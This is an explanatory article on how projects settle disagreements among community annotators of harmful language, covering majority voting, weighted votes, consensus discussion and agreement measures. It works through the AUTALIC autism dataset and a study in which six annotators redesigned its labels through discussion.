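# Community members as annotators of harmful language: settling disagreement by discussion, and what it costs

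## Labels, annotators and the ways to settle a disagreement

Harmful-language datasets are collections of texts, mostly social media posts, in which people called annotators have marked what is hateful, abusive or demeaning towards a group. Annotators choose from a label scheme, a list of permitted labels with their definitions. Developers use the labels to train classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) and to score classifiers and language models by how often their output matches the labels. Both uses treat the labels as the correct answers, which is why they are usually called ground truth. A wrong label in the training data trains the classifier towards a wrong answer, and one in the test data causes a correct answer to be counted as an error.

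Some projects recruit a few community annotators, people who belong to the group that the texts describe or target, and treat their judgment as the ground truth. For instance, autistic people label sentences about autism. These annotators also disagree with one another, and the project then has to decide which label is correct.

### Why annotators disagree

Three annotators separately judge whether an invented sentence is ableist, meaning that it demeans disabled people. The sentence is "My brother is so autistic about his trains, he won't let anyone touch them." Ana and Ben label it ableist because the writer uses a diagnosis to mean fussiness. Carla does not, because she thinks the brother may really be autistic, and so may the writer. This makes the sentence a contested item, a text that annotators labelled differently before any discussion.

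Carla's doubt comes from missing context. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), Arhin, Baldini and colleagues re-annotated samples from three toxicity datasets and found fragments such as "why Arabs lose wars", which the original annotators had labelled although nothing showed what the writer meant. Sometimes the missing context is the speaker's identity. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt. Nobody can tell whether a text containing such a slur is hate speech without knowing who wrote it.

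Annotators can also agree on all the facts and still draw the line in different places. In HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that 42.6% of the disagreement was between "hate speech" and "offensive", which fits the idea that annotators have different thresholds for hate. An even spread across the three pairs of labels would put about a third of the disagreement there, so the excess is real but moderate. Annotators also disagree because guidelines are unclear, for example about whether affectionate uses of a diagnosis count, and because they make mistakes.

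Estimates of how much each cause contributes depend on who makes them. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a trained linguist sorted 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had disagreed, according to the cause of the disagreement. The linguist attributed 66% to the workers' differing beliefs and sensitivities, 20% to ambiguity such as sarcasm or metaphor, 14% to missing information, and only 12 tweets to carelessness. But the linguist inferred the workers' motives from the tweets and assigned more than one cause to about 40% of them. The original project had also screened out careless workers.

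In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) let annotators explain their answers. Three people had answered a series of questions about what Reddit comments implied, and for 47 English comments they reviewed their answers alongside each other's. Their original answers were identical on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. Agreement rose to at least 72% on every question once they had corrected their slips and differing answers that they all accepted as compatible no longer counted as disagreement. Slips alone affected 2% to 21% of comments, far more than the linguist could detect from outside. Some disagreement clearly goes away when people review their answers, but the percentages will not carry over to a simple yes-or-no label, because the sample is tiny, the questions were unusually detailed, and the annotators had already agreed that these comments carried a toxic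 implication.

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reducible disagreement, which more context, expertise or time would remove, from irreducible disagreement, which would survive all three. Discussion can give Carla a fact she lacked, but it can also persuade her to drop a view that wasn't based on missing information. The final label doesn't show which happened.

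### Why projects recruit from the group

Community annotators know things that outsiders often miss, such as the group's slang, the history behind a phrase, which slurs members have reclaimed and which organisations they distrust. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites earlier work by Patton and colleagues in which annotators with lived experience of a topic read texts differently from graduate students without it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, reports that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. They may have better knowledge or a lower threshold for flagging, and the finding alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

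The other reason is about who decides what counts as harmful. Munir and colleagues argue that communities should help write the definitions of harm, not just apply someone else's. A general pool of annotators can leave them with no say. Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, illustrate this with the statement "women should just stay in the kitchen". If four men find it harmless while one man and two women find it offensive, a majority vote labels it harmless.

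Membership in a group is only a rough guide to what a person knows. Munir and colleagues warn against using age, gender or race as a stand-in for experience, and feminist philosophers distinguish belonging to a group from holding a standpoint, a critical understanding that the group develops together. Ana, Ben and Carla could all be autistic and still split two to one on a label.

### What a project can do with the split

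Aggregation is any rule that turns several annotators' labels for one item into a single label. Researchers can also keep the labels separate or discard the item.

| Choice | What happens | Result for the train sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The project keeps the label that most annotators chose independently | Ableist, by two to one |
| Adjudication | Another person, often an expert, decides | Whatever that person decides |
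| Consensus discussion | The annotators talk until they settle on a label or record that they cannot | Either label, or "no consensus" |
| Weighting | Some annotators' labels count for more | Not ableist, if Carla outweighs the other two together |
| Dropping | The project removes the item | The sentence disappears |
| Keeping every label | The project stores the individual labels or their shares | Two-thirds ableist |

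Majority voting is the most common way to settle a disagreement. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and counted 48 that used a simple majority, 27 that brought in extra annotators, 9 that discarded disputed items and 8 that held meetings to resolve them. They found no description of the method for another 31. They consider meetings underused and more robust than voting, though they did not measure the quality of the resulting labels.

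A majority vote takes little effort, and anyone with the raw labels can repeat it, but it hides the difference between a two-to-one split and a unanimous verdict. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a small, older language model, on HateXplain's majority labels. When the model made mistakes on boundary cases, its average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for a version with a separate output for each annotator. The second version was not more accurate, though. Its accuracy fell by 28 percentage points from agreed to disputed posts, compared with 22 for the majority-vote version.

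An adjudicator may choose a label that neither annotator chose. For *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020), annotators worked in pairs and an expert settled their disagreements. The expert chose a third category in 347 cases, most often "criticism" where one annotator had said "hostility" and the other had seen nothing. That may well be a sensible middle reading. But in a project that recruited autistic annotators for their judgment, letting a non-autistic adjudicator overrule both of them would defeat the purpose.

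Weighting votes requires a way to choose the weights. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, estimates how often each annotator chooses each label, depending on the true label. Since the true labels are unknown, the method first estimates them from the votes, uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates, then uses those rates to re-estimate the labels, and repeats. It suits crowd work where some annotators are careless or dishonest. But if Carla has a higher threshold for "ableist" than the others, the method will treat her threshold as a pattern of error.

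Dropping disputed items makes a dataset look less ambiguous than the language it came from. Dehghan and colleagues, working with Turkish tweets, found that keeping only items with full agreement systematically removes the harder examples. Filtering can also treat labels unequally. *AustroTox* (2024), a dataset of Austrian German comments, keeps a comment as offensive if three of five annotators label it that way, but drops it if only two do.

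Keeping every label avoids these losses but requires more annotators. The Jigsaw dataset of online comments scores each text by the share of annotators who found it toxic. Arhin and colleagues point out that one vote in three gives a score of 0.33 while 100 votes in 1,000 give 0.10, so the size of the panel can affect the score more than the text does. A community panel of three can produce only four possible scores.

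Unlike all of these methods, discussion lets annotators hear each other's reasons before the label becomes final. In *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021), the team met weekly, looked terms up in sources such as Urban Dictionary, and drew on members' different cultural backgrounds. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators could record "No consensus" if they still differed after meeting, or "Cannot say" if they agreed that nobody could tell, for instance because the answer depended on who was speaking. Ana, Ben and Carla might well choose one of these labels.

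### The trouble with the word "consensus"

Many papers use "consensus" for agreement reached without discussion. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) defines it as at least two of three answers agreeing, which is a majority vote. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), by contrast, two annotators labelled every comment alone and then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Munir and colleagues use both senses. The "consensus trap" in their title refers chiefly to majority voting, but they settled their own disagreements about which papers to include by team discussion "until consensus is reached".

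Some projects combine procedures and also use the terms for them loosely. *Developing a Multilingual Annotated Corpus of Misogyny and Aggression* (2020) describes a team that conferred over difficult comments and then voted, and it calls the result a consensus. The term "adjudication" is also ambiguous. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) uses it both for a plain majority vote among crowd workers and for discussion plus a vote among experts. The important details in a methods section are whether the annotators spoke to each other before the final label and whether they could finish without one.

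### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which annotators gave the same label. It misleads when one label is rare, as harmful labels often are, because two people who clear nearly everything will agree nearly always. Agreement coefficients correct for this. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

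where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Suppose two annotators label 100 sentences. Both mark the same 4 as ableist, each marks 7 more that the other clears, and both clear the remaining 82. They agree on 86 sentences, so observed agreement is 0.86. Each marks 11 sentences. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would mark a given sentence with probability 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.012, and both would clear it with probability 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.792. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.804, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.28. The low figure is fair because they agreed on only 4 of the 18 sentences that at least one of them marked.

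If both annotators had marked the same 43 sentences and cleared the same 43, and each had still marked 7 that the other cleared, raw agreement would still be 86%, but chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.72. The two annotators of the Balkan comments agreed on 94% and had a kappa of 0.87, which is possible only because their data had a much more even balance of toxic and harmless comments than the first example.

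Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. It averages agreement over all pairs of annotators and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It works with missing labels and with ordered scales such as mild, moderate and severe.

There is no standard threshold for acceptable agreement between annotators. A kappa of 0.28 is "fair" on one common scale, while Krippendorff regards labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), which sets out these scales, calls the boundaries arbitrary and adds that high agreement does not guarantee good labels, because annotators can consistently make the same mistakes.

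### Guidelines that invite opinions and guidelines that overrule them

Whether a low kappa is a problem depends on what the project asked its annotators to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which annotators are encouraged to give their own view, from prescriptive guidelines, under which they must apply one view that the project has written down. (NLP is natural language processing, the computing field that works on human language.) Descriptive guidelines suit a researcher studying how opinions about hate differ, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

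In one experiment, 60 people randomly divided into three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Their average agreement was 73.9%, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20. A second group, given detailed criteria for hate speech, agreed much more often, at 93.7% and 0.78. The third group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition, and their agreement was no better than the first group's, at 72.5% and 0.15.

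Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means that an annotator misread the rules or that the rules themselves are flawed, and either problem needs fixing. Under descriptive guidelines, a disagreement may be a difference of opinion that the project set out to record, or it may be a mistake, and the labels alone do not show which. Röttger and colleagues favour neither approach in general, but they object to projects that never choose between them, because the resulting labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one standard.

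Consensus discussion falls between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. Each annotator first labels alone and brings their own reasons to the discussion, as in a descriptive project, but the group ends with one label for everybody, as in a prescriptive one. Unlike in a prescriptive project, nobody has written the standard down beforehand. Röttger and colleagues count it as a strength of prescriptive guidelines that outsiders can read the view behind the labels and dispute it. A discussion offers this only if the annotators turn their decisions into written rules or at least record their reasons, and many projects report no such step. Of the 24 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey whose makers held annotator meetings, only 10 came with an explicit statement that the meetings had led to changes in the guidelines.

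## The AUTALIC dataset: majority vote and weighted vote on the same labels

AUTALIC is a dataset of 2,400 English sentences from Reddit, mostly about autism. Three people judged whether each sentence was ableist towards autistic people. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) treated the majority's answer as the ground truth but also released every individual label, because researchers increasingly want to study disagreement. A later study combined the same nine annotators' labels by a weighted vote. Comparing the two methods shows how much a new voting rule can change when the annotators stay the same.

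### Nine annotators in three teams

The annotators were undergraduate volunteers, unpaid but offered authorship on the paper. The abstract calls them trained experts. Their training was an online orientation on the history of anti-autistic discrimination, with a tutorial video and a glossary of community slang and abbreviations that they could edit as they worked. At least three described themselves as neurodivergent, a category that includes autistic people but also, for example, people with ADHD. Rizvi and colleagues do not say how many were autistic, and they destroyed the personal data after the analysis. AUTALIC is therefore only partly the work of community annotators.

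The project divided the sentences into three sets of 800 and randomly assigned three annotators to each set. If exactly three of the nine annotators were neurodivergent, random assignment would leave at least one set without a neurodivergent annotator about two-thirds of the time.

Annotators saw each sentence with the sentences around it and labelled it "ableist", "not ableist" or "needs more context". They used a definition of ableism from the Center for Disability Rights, an American advocacy organisation, which covers beliefs that devalue disabled people or assume that they need fixing. In an orientation, they learned that the claim that a vaccine causes autism counted as ableist, and that "At least I am not autistic" differs from "I am not autistic" because "at least" implies relief. They had to judge many other cases themselves, such as "That's so autistic", so the guidelines were only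 partly prescriptive.

The third label covered sentences that were too ambiguous to judge as well as sentences unrelated to disability. When the researchers measured agreement, they merged this label with "not ableist", on the annotators' advice. As a result, an annotator who could not tell counts as one who saw no ableism. In a later project on anti-autistic language, six annotators redesigned the labels through discussion.

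Agreement was low, with an overall Fleiss's kappa of 0.25. The separate figures for the three teams were 0.125, 0.307 and 0.191, which average 0.21. Agreement on subtle ableism was also generally low in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), in which 110 participants across seven surveys looked for ableism in short stories. Yet in five of the surveys, more than half of the participants thought the story as a whole contained ableism. Readers may agree that a text contains ableism without agreeing on which sentences contain it, and AUTALIC's annotators labelled single sentences.

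Some of the disagreement was probably noise. In a pilot with different label schemes, the AUTALIC annotators' average self-agreement score was −0.06, no better than chance. Rizvi and colleagues present the later average of 0.21 as a major improvement, but the comparison is weak because the first number measures one person's consistency and the second measures agreement between people. Still, a person who gives the same sentence different labels on different occasions is making at least some errors, and voting is good at removing such errors.

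### What the vote removed

The annotators produced 7,200 labels, of which 1,023 (14%) were "ableist", 5,582 were "not ableist" and 595 were "needs more context". After the majority vote, only 242 sentences (10%) had the label "ableist".

The fall from 14% to 10% understates how often annotators were outvoted. Each of the 242 sentences had two or three "ableist" votes, so together they account for at most 726 of the 1,023. The remaining votes, at least 297, came from annotators who marked a sentence as ableist when neither teammate did. At least 297 sentences therefore had one outvoted "ableist" label, more than the 242 that kept the label.

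Combining the kappa of 0.25 with how often annotators chose "ableist" gives a closer estimate, which is that they disagreed on roughly 660 sentences. The breakdown below is calculated from the published totals, not counted from the released labels.

| "Ableist" votes | Estimated number of sentences | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 60 | Ableist |
| Two | 180 | Ableist |
| One | 480 | Not ableist |
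| None | 1,680 | Not ableist |

Using the team average of 0.21 instead changes the first three rows only slightly, to about 45, 200 and 495. Either way, for every sentence labeled ableist in the dataset, about two others are not labeled ableist even though one trained annotator called them ableist.

These lone votes could be mistakes. If each annotator independently mismarked 8% or 9% of harmless sentences, the teams would produce about 480 lone votes in total. But they would produce the same number if, in a fifth of the sentences, one member of each team recognised ableism that the other two missed. The released labels could show whether the lone votes come mainly from one person per team, but not whether that person knew more or just had a lower threshold.

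Voting did not decide every case. Rizvi and colleagues describe 59 sentences with the highest level of disagreement. These tended to use medical language or stereotypes, or to need more context than the neighbouring sentences gave. With three annotators and three labels, the highest possible disagreement is one vote for each label, which leaves no majority.

One of the disputed sentences was "Is anyone here a High Functioning Autist?" The project regards functioning labels such as "high functioning" as ableist because they sort autistic people by their supposed economic value. But the writer might be autistic and looking for advice, as the preceding sentence, about the writer's own social difficulties, suggests. The project classified sentences like this as "not ableist" because the opposite label could lead to unfair censorship of an autistic person asking for help.

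That argument is about which mistake would do more harm. It makes sense for a moderator deciding whether to delete a post, although the project's terms of use forbid automated moderation without permission. It applies less well when researchers use the dataset to test whether a language model can recognise ableism. A model that flags the functioning label as ableist, for the reason the project itself gives, would be marked wrong.

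### When three votes are better than one

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *Jury theorems* explains that Condorcet assumed voters have independent chances of choosing the correct alternative, and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If both assumptions hold, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and it becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Get Another Label* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) applies this reasoning to people labelling data.

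Suppose three annotators are each right with probability p. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The vote is right in both situations, so its probability of being right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the annotators share, whether toward the right label or the wrong one. If three annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the vote is right 78% of the time, a useful gain for a procedure that needs no meetings and no judgment about whom to trust. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35% of the time, and with five such annotators the figure drops to 32%.

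An annotator's p need not be the same for every sentence, though. Imagine a team in which all three members judge obvious cases correctly 95% of the time, but only one recognises subtle ableism. On subtly ableist sentences, she is right 90% of the time and her teammates 30%. The vote is right if she is right and at least one teammate agrees, or if she is wrong and both teammates are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.7²) + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.468

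The team is right less than half the time on the sentences where her knowledge matters most, although she would have been right nine times in ten on her own.

Overall accuracy would hide the vote's failures on subtle ableism. If one sentence in ten is subtly ableist and the rest are obvious, the vote is right on 94.0% of all sentences and she is right on 94.5%. The scores are close because the vote removes a few careless errors from the obvious cases. A project that checked only overall accuracy would see little reason to prefer her judgment, even though its ground truth would miss more than half of the subtle ableism.

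Sheng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an annotator's accuracy is the same for every item. Even then, they show that a vote can be less accurate than the best annotator. Their formula gives three annotators with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% a combined accuracy of 78.8%. The practical argument for voting is that nobody can identify the best annotator without already having the correct answers, and AUTALIC has no outside answer key.

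The independence assumption is also doubtful here. All nine annotators attended the same orientation, and the project let team members discuss the content and the task and revise earlier labels as their understanding changed. This contact probably improved some labels. But if three annotators take the same misconception from their training, they will make the same mistake, and the majority vote will be wrong too. In the extreme case where three annotators always give identical answers and are each right 70% of the time, their vote is also right 70% of the time.

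### When annotators apply different thresholds

Condorcet's argument holds only if a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Muhumuza and colleagues doubt that one exists for many hateful posts. Their 42.6% figure for boundary disagreement comes from HateXplain's test set. In 405 of its 950 disputed posts, the annotators all saw something harmful and disagreed only over whether it was "hate speech" or "offensive".

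They also tested whether careless reading could explain the splits. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that led them to their labels, so the researchers compared the highlights of two people who chose different labels for the same post. They measured overlap as the number of words both people had highlighted divided by the number that at least one had highlighted. The overlap was at least 0.3 for 73.1% of the pairs and above 0.5 for 58.2%, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was about the same for annotators who disagreed (0.586) as for those who agreed (0.568).

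This is evidence that annotators were paying attention, but weaker evidence that they understood the post in the same way. Two people can highlight the same slur while one takes it for an attack and the other for banter between friends, and a short post may contain only one word worth highlighting. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three annotators per post, with no information about their backgrounds, are too few to separate different thresholds from noise. They are less careful in the abstract on the conference website, where they state that annotators differ at the boundary because they hold different values, "not because one is wrong".

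The abstract also reports a chi-square statistic of 135.2 beside the 42.6%, as though it tested that concentration. In the results, the statistic tests whether annotators disagree more about some categories than others. They do, splitting on 67.9% of offensive posts, 50.5% of hateful ones and 35.5% of normal ones. The offensive category is likely to be the most disputed because it lies between the other two.

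If annotators split because their thresholds differ, the formula for p no longer applies. Suppose three annotators agree on how demeaning each sentence is and differ only in how demeaning it must be before they call it ableist. The majority label is then always the one chosen by the annotator with the middle threshold. Each AUTALIC team labelled its own 800 sentences, so the dataset may contain three different standards, each set by the middle member of a randomly assembled team. A shared orientation would bring those standards closer, but a within-team kappa between 0.125 and 0.307 gives little reason to think it made them equal.

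### Weighting the annotators by psychological tests

If a majority can outvote the person who understands the language best, an obvious remedy is to give that person's vote more weight. *Annotator Positionality as Signal* (Naba Rizvi and others, May 2026) tried this with the nine AUTALIC annotators, giving more weight to those whose test results suggested that they were autistic or held accepting attitudes.

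The weights combine the results of three tests. The Autism-Spectrum Quotient is a questionnaire about autistic traits, and the Societal Attitudes Toward Autism scale is one about explicit acceptance of autistic people. The third, an Implicit Association Test, uses how quickly people sort items into categories to estimate whether their associations with autism are positive or negative. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) had used the same tests to describe people who labelled 1,121 AUTALIC sentences, and the 2026 study used the scores to weight votes.

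Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, reused the weighted labels and set out the calculation:

1. Rescale each test so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Reverse the implicit test so that less bias gives a higher score.
2. Average an annotator's three rescaled scores to get a trust score.
3. Divide the trust score by the average trust score of the annotator's team. The result is the annotator's weight, and the average weight in every team is 1.
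4. For each sentence, take the weighted average of the labels, where 1 is ableist and 0 is not. The cut-off for "ableist" is 0.5.

The third step makes an annotator's weight depend on who else is in the team. Someone with a trust score of 0.7 has a weight above 1 in a team that averages 0.6, and below 1 in a team that averages 0.8. The method cannot compensate for a team in which nobody understands autism well, because that team's three weights still add up to 3.

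The weights ran from 0.881 to 1.168, which is too narrow a range to matter in an ordinary split. Take Ana, Ben and Carla again, and suppose that Ana and Ben each have a trust score of 0.55 while Carla has 0.70. The team average is 0.60, so Ana and Ben have weights of about 0.917 and Carla about 1.167, almost the largest weight in the study. Ana and Ben call the train sentence ableist and Carla does not. Its score is

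(0.917 × 1 + 0.917 × 1 + 1.167 × 0) / 3 = 0.61

With equal weights, the score would be 0.67. Both scores are above 0.5, so the sentence is labeled ableist either way. If the votes were reversed and only Carla called it ableist, the score would be 0.39 and the sentence would be labeled not ableist, which again matches the majority vote.

The same holds for every two-to-one split. The three weights add up to 3, so one annotator can outvote the other two only with a weight above 1.5, and no annotator's weight came close. When all three annotators give a label of 0 or 1, the weighted vote must therefore produce the same ground truth as the majority vote.

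*Annotator Positionality as Signal* reports that kappa shifted by −0.012 after weighting and that the rankings of the language models it tested stayed stable. The weights alone could not have produced even this small shift from complete sets of 0/1 labels, so something else must have changed some labels or the set of sentences.

The "needs more context" labels are one possible source of the difference between the two votes, because AUTALIC stores them as −1. If two annotators say "ableist" and the third says "needs more context", the majority label is "ableist". But a formula that treats −1 as an ordinary number gives a score of (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.33 with equal weights, which is below the 0.5 cut-off. No weights in the study's range would raise the score to 0.5, so the −1 coding would change the label to "not ableist" regardless of the annotators' test scores.

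If only two annotators labelled a sentence and they disagreed, a majority vote would be tied, but the weighted vote would produce the label of the annotator with the higher weight. The psychological test results would then determine the label. The same would happen if the calculation left out the −1 labels instead of counting them as numbers.

The derivation does not specify how it treats either case. Rizvi and colleagues describe the labels as binary, which suggests that somebody had already merged −1 with 0 and makes missing labels the more likely explanation. The weighted study also used a subset of 2,120 sentences, of which 1,997 were usable, so gaps in the data are plausible. Comparing the two sets of labels sentence by sentence would show which explanation is correct.

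The stable model rankings are therefore very weak evidence of whether majority voting is fair to autistic annotators, because two nearly identical answer keys will rank models in nearly the same order, whoever is right about the disputed sentences. For the same reason, the small shift cannot support the claim in *Algorithmic Fragility* that the earlier study established a systematic under-representation of people close to the autistic community. AUTALIC, with its several hundred outvoted "ableist" labels, may well under-represent them, but these weights could not have corrected that.

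Stronger weights can also give one annotator too much power. *Annotator Positionality as Signal* tried the three tests separately as well, and weighting by autistic traits alone failed. The formula shows one way this can happen. With a single test, the lowest scorer has a trust score of 0 and therefore no vote. If one person scores far above everyone else, the rescaling pushes the others towards 0. In a team with rescaled scores of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, the highest scorer would have a weight of 2.3, enough to overrule both teammates on every sentence. Averaging the three tests reduces such extremes, but here it evens out the weights so much that the weighted vote becomes a majority vote.

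### Choosing annotators for their opinions

Even if a project found weights strong enough to change labels without letting one person decide everything, there would be a serious objection to basing them on attitudes. Someone who accepts autism as a form of human diversity is likely to see more ableism in a sentence about curing it than someone who regards autism as a disease. Giving the first person's vote more weight moves the labels towards that person's view. The project cannot cite those labels as evidence that the view is correct, because that view influenced them.

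The objection is strongest against a descriptive project, since a survey that gave extra votes to respondents with approved opinions would be worthless. But AUTALIC did not set out to sample opinion neutrally. Its orientation taught annotators to reject the medical model, which treats autism as a set of deficits, and to regard neurological differences as valid. A project that has openly adopted a standard may reasonably trust the people who can apply it. An annotator hostile to autistic people may apply AUTALIC's standard badly, so an attitude test can be defended as a check on competence.

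That is a fair argument for excluding hostile annotators, but it is much less convincing for small differences among nine volunteers who had all accepted the training. Some had joined because they were already committed to neurodiversity. The method measures their attitudes relative to one another, and the rescaling always puts someone at the bottom, even if all nine are highly accepting. It also doesn't test whether higher scorers apply the definition more accurately.

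The implicit test has weak support as a guide to labelling. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), annotators took an Implicit Association Test about the social groups mentioned in the posts they had labelled. A one-point increase in bias against a group was associated with only 0.1% more hate labels for posts about that group. This effect is negligible if the points are on the standardised scale psychologists often use, which spans about four points, but could be larger if they are milliseconds of reaction time. The result concerns the number of hate labels and does not directly show whether they were right. Still, it is hard to justify giving this test a third of the trust score without further evidence.

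A different weakness of the trait questionnaire is that it does not test knowledge of the community's slang, its history or its arguments about functioning labels, so a high score is poor evidence of that knowledge. Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that the instruments come from the medical model of disability and that autistic people may object to their language. It is somewhat awkward that the annotators were taught in their orientation that the medical model is a source of ableism, and then had their judgments of ableism weighted by their scores on tests rooted in that model.

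A project that wants autistic people's judgment can recruit autistic annotators. In one project, two autistic adults relabelled some AUTALIC sentences and settled their disagreements by discussion. A project that recruits this way still has to decide how to handle disagreements, but it no longer needs a questionnaire to guess which annotators might be autistic.

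## Six annotators who redesigned the labels by discussing them

Majority and weighted votes combine annotators' answers without changing the labels. But frequent disagreement can mean that the labels are hard to apply, and the people applying them are well placed to explain why. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* (Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues, 2025), six annotators labeled sentences about autism, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and suggested changes to the labels before the next round. Agreement rose from worse than chance to moderate. The annotators asked for more labels at first, but by the end they wanted only two.

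The journal received the study in July 2024, three months before the AUTALIC paper came out, and published it in November 2025. The six annotators settled on a scheme close to the simple one that Rizvi and colleagues adopted for AUTALIC.

### The annotators and the sentences

An autistic researcher led the study. Four of the six annotators were neurodivergent, though the paper does not report how many were autistic. One annotator was an expert in detecting hate speech in text, and most of the others were graduate students at American universities. The group also included a participant-observer, who labelled sentences with the rest and helped the researchers interpret the discussions.

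The researchers drew the sentences from a pool of 11,596, which they had collected by searching Twitter and Reddit datasets for "autism", "autistic" and the r-word, a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Each round used a new random set, so annotators could not raise their agreement just by remembering their earlier decisions. After each round, the annotators discussed the most disputed sentences while the researchers noted why each person had chosen a label. The researchers did not show them the agreement scores, so they were less tempted to agree in order to raise the scores.

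### Six rounds and a design session

Round 1 had three labels. "Explicitly ableist" meant slurs, violent language or harmful stereotypes. "Implicitly ableist" covered all other ableism, including descriptions of autism as a disease, and "not ableist" covered the rest. The annotators then asked for a label for sentences that had nothing to do with autism, such as a complaint about a missed webinar. Round 2 added "unrelated", which also covered incomplete and incomprehensible text.

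In round 3, the annotators separated language that targets autistic people ("anti-autistic") from language that demeans disabled people more generally ("ableist"). They kept an implicit and an explicit version of each, and had six labels in all. In round 4, they cut these to "anti-autistic", "not anti-autistic" and "unrelated".

The last two rounds used other techniques. In "black-box" annotation, annotators answered fixed questions about a sentence, and a hidden formula turned the answers into a score. A score of 0 meant not ableist and 3 meant explicitly anti-autistic, with implicit ableism and ableism aimed at other disabled people in between. Sentences that were unrelated or needed more context got −1. In round 6, annotators saw two sentences at a time and picked the more ableist one.

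| Round | What annotators chose between | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicitly ableist, implicitly ableist, not ableist | −0.3 |
| 2 | The same labels plus "unrelated" | 0.2 |
| 3 | Six labels, separating ableist from anti-autistic | Little better than round 2 |
| 4 | Anti-autistic, not anti-autistic, unrelated | Highest overall |
| 5 | Answers to fixed questions, scored from −1 to 3 | Lower than round 4 |
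| 6 | Which of two sentences is more ableist | Lowest of the last three techniques among annotator pairs |

In their text, Rizvi and colleagues give coefficients only for the first two rounds. They say that agreement later rose to "moderate", which on the usual scale means a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60.

The starting kappa of −0.3 is well below chance. If two annotators each call half of the sentences ableist, they will agree on about 50 in 100 by chance, and a kappa of −0.3 means that they agreed on only 35. The score must describe a pair or a small group, because six annotators choosing between two labels can't disagree that much. Even if they split three against three on every sentence, 6 of the 15 possible pairs (40%) would agree, which gives a kappa of −0.2. Carelessness pushes kappa towards 0, so annotators who score well below 0 are more likely to be reading the labels in opposite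 ways, unless the set of sentences was very small.

After the six rounds, the annotators from rounds 4 to 6 met on Zoom for a co-design session, where they helped design the labelling scheme. They discussed the round 4 sentences, then relabelled sentences alone and again with a partner, with whom they also worked out labels of their own. They repeated this with a different partner before a final discussion with everyone. The group agreed that the best scheme was to label each sentence as anti-autistic or not, and to label sentences that needed more context as not anti-autistic.

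### What the annotators disagreed about

The discussions revealed that the annotators had been looking for different things. Some searched for slurs. Others tried to work out the writer's intent from the name of the Reddit forum or from signs that the writer was autistic. Others judged the impact, meaning violent language or likely harm to an autistic person or to autistic people as a group. These approaches can lead to different labels for the same sentence. For example, someone looking for immediate harm may see none in the claim that vaccines will give your child autism, although the claim spreads a stereotype that harms autistic people over time.

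Annotators also disagreed about medical language, even though the guidelines counted describing autism as an illness, or talking about curing or diagnosing it, as implicit ableism. They all thought calling autistic people "atypical" was ableist, but some considered it explicit because it treats non-autistic people as the norm, and others considered it implicit because it contains no slur.

More than half of the difficult sentences needed more context. One expressed sympathy for somebody who had a bad "Autism Speaks race". Autism Speaks is an American charity that autistic activists accuse of spreading dehumanising stereotypes, and the annotators did not know which event the writer meant. It may have been a NASCAR race, since one at Dover carried the charity's name for several years. In another sentence, "if they have never 'handled' an autistic kid before, don't feel bad!", the quotation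 marks around "handled" could have been sarcastic or marked somebody else's word.

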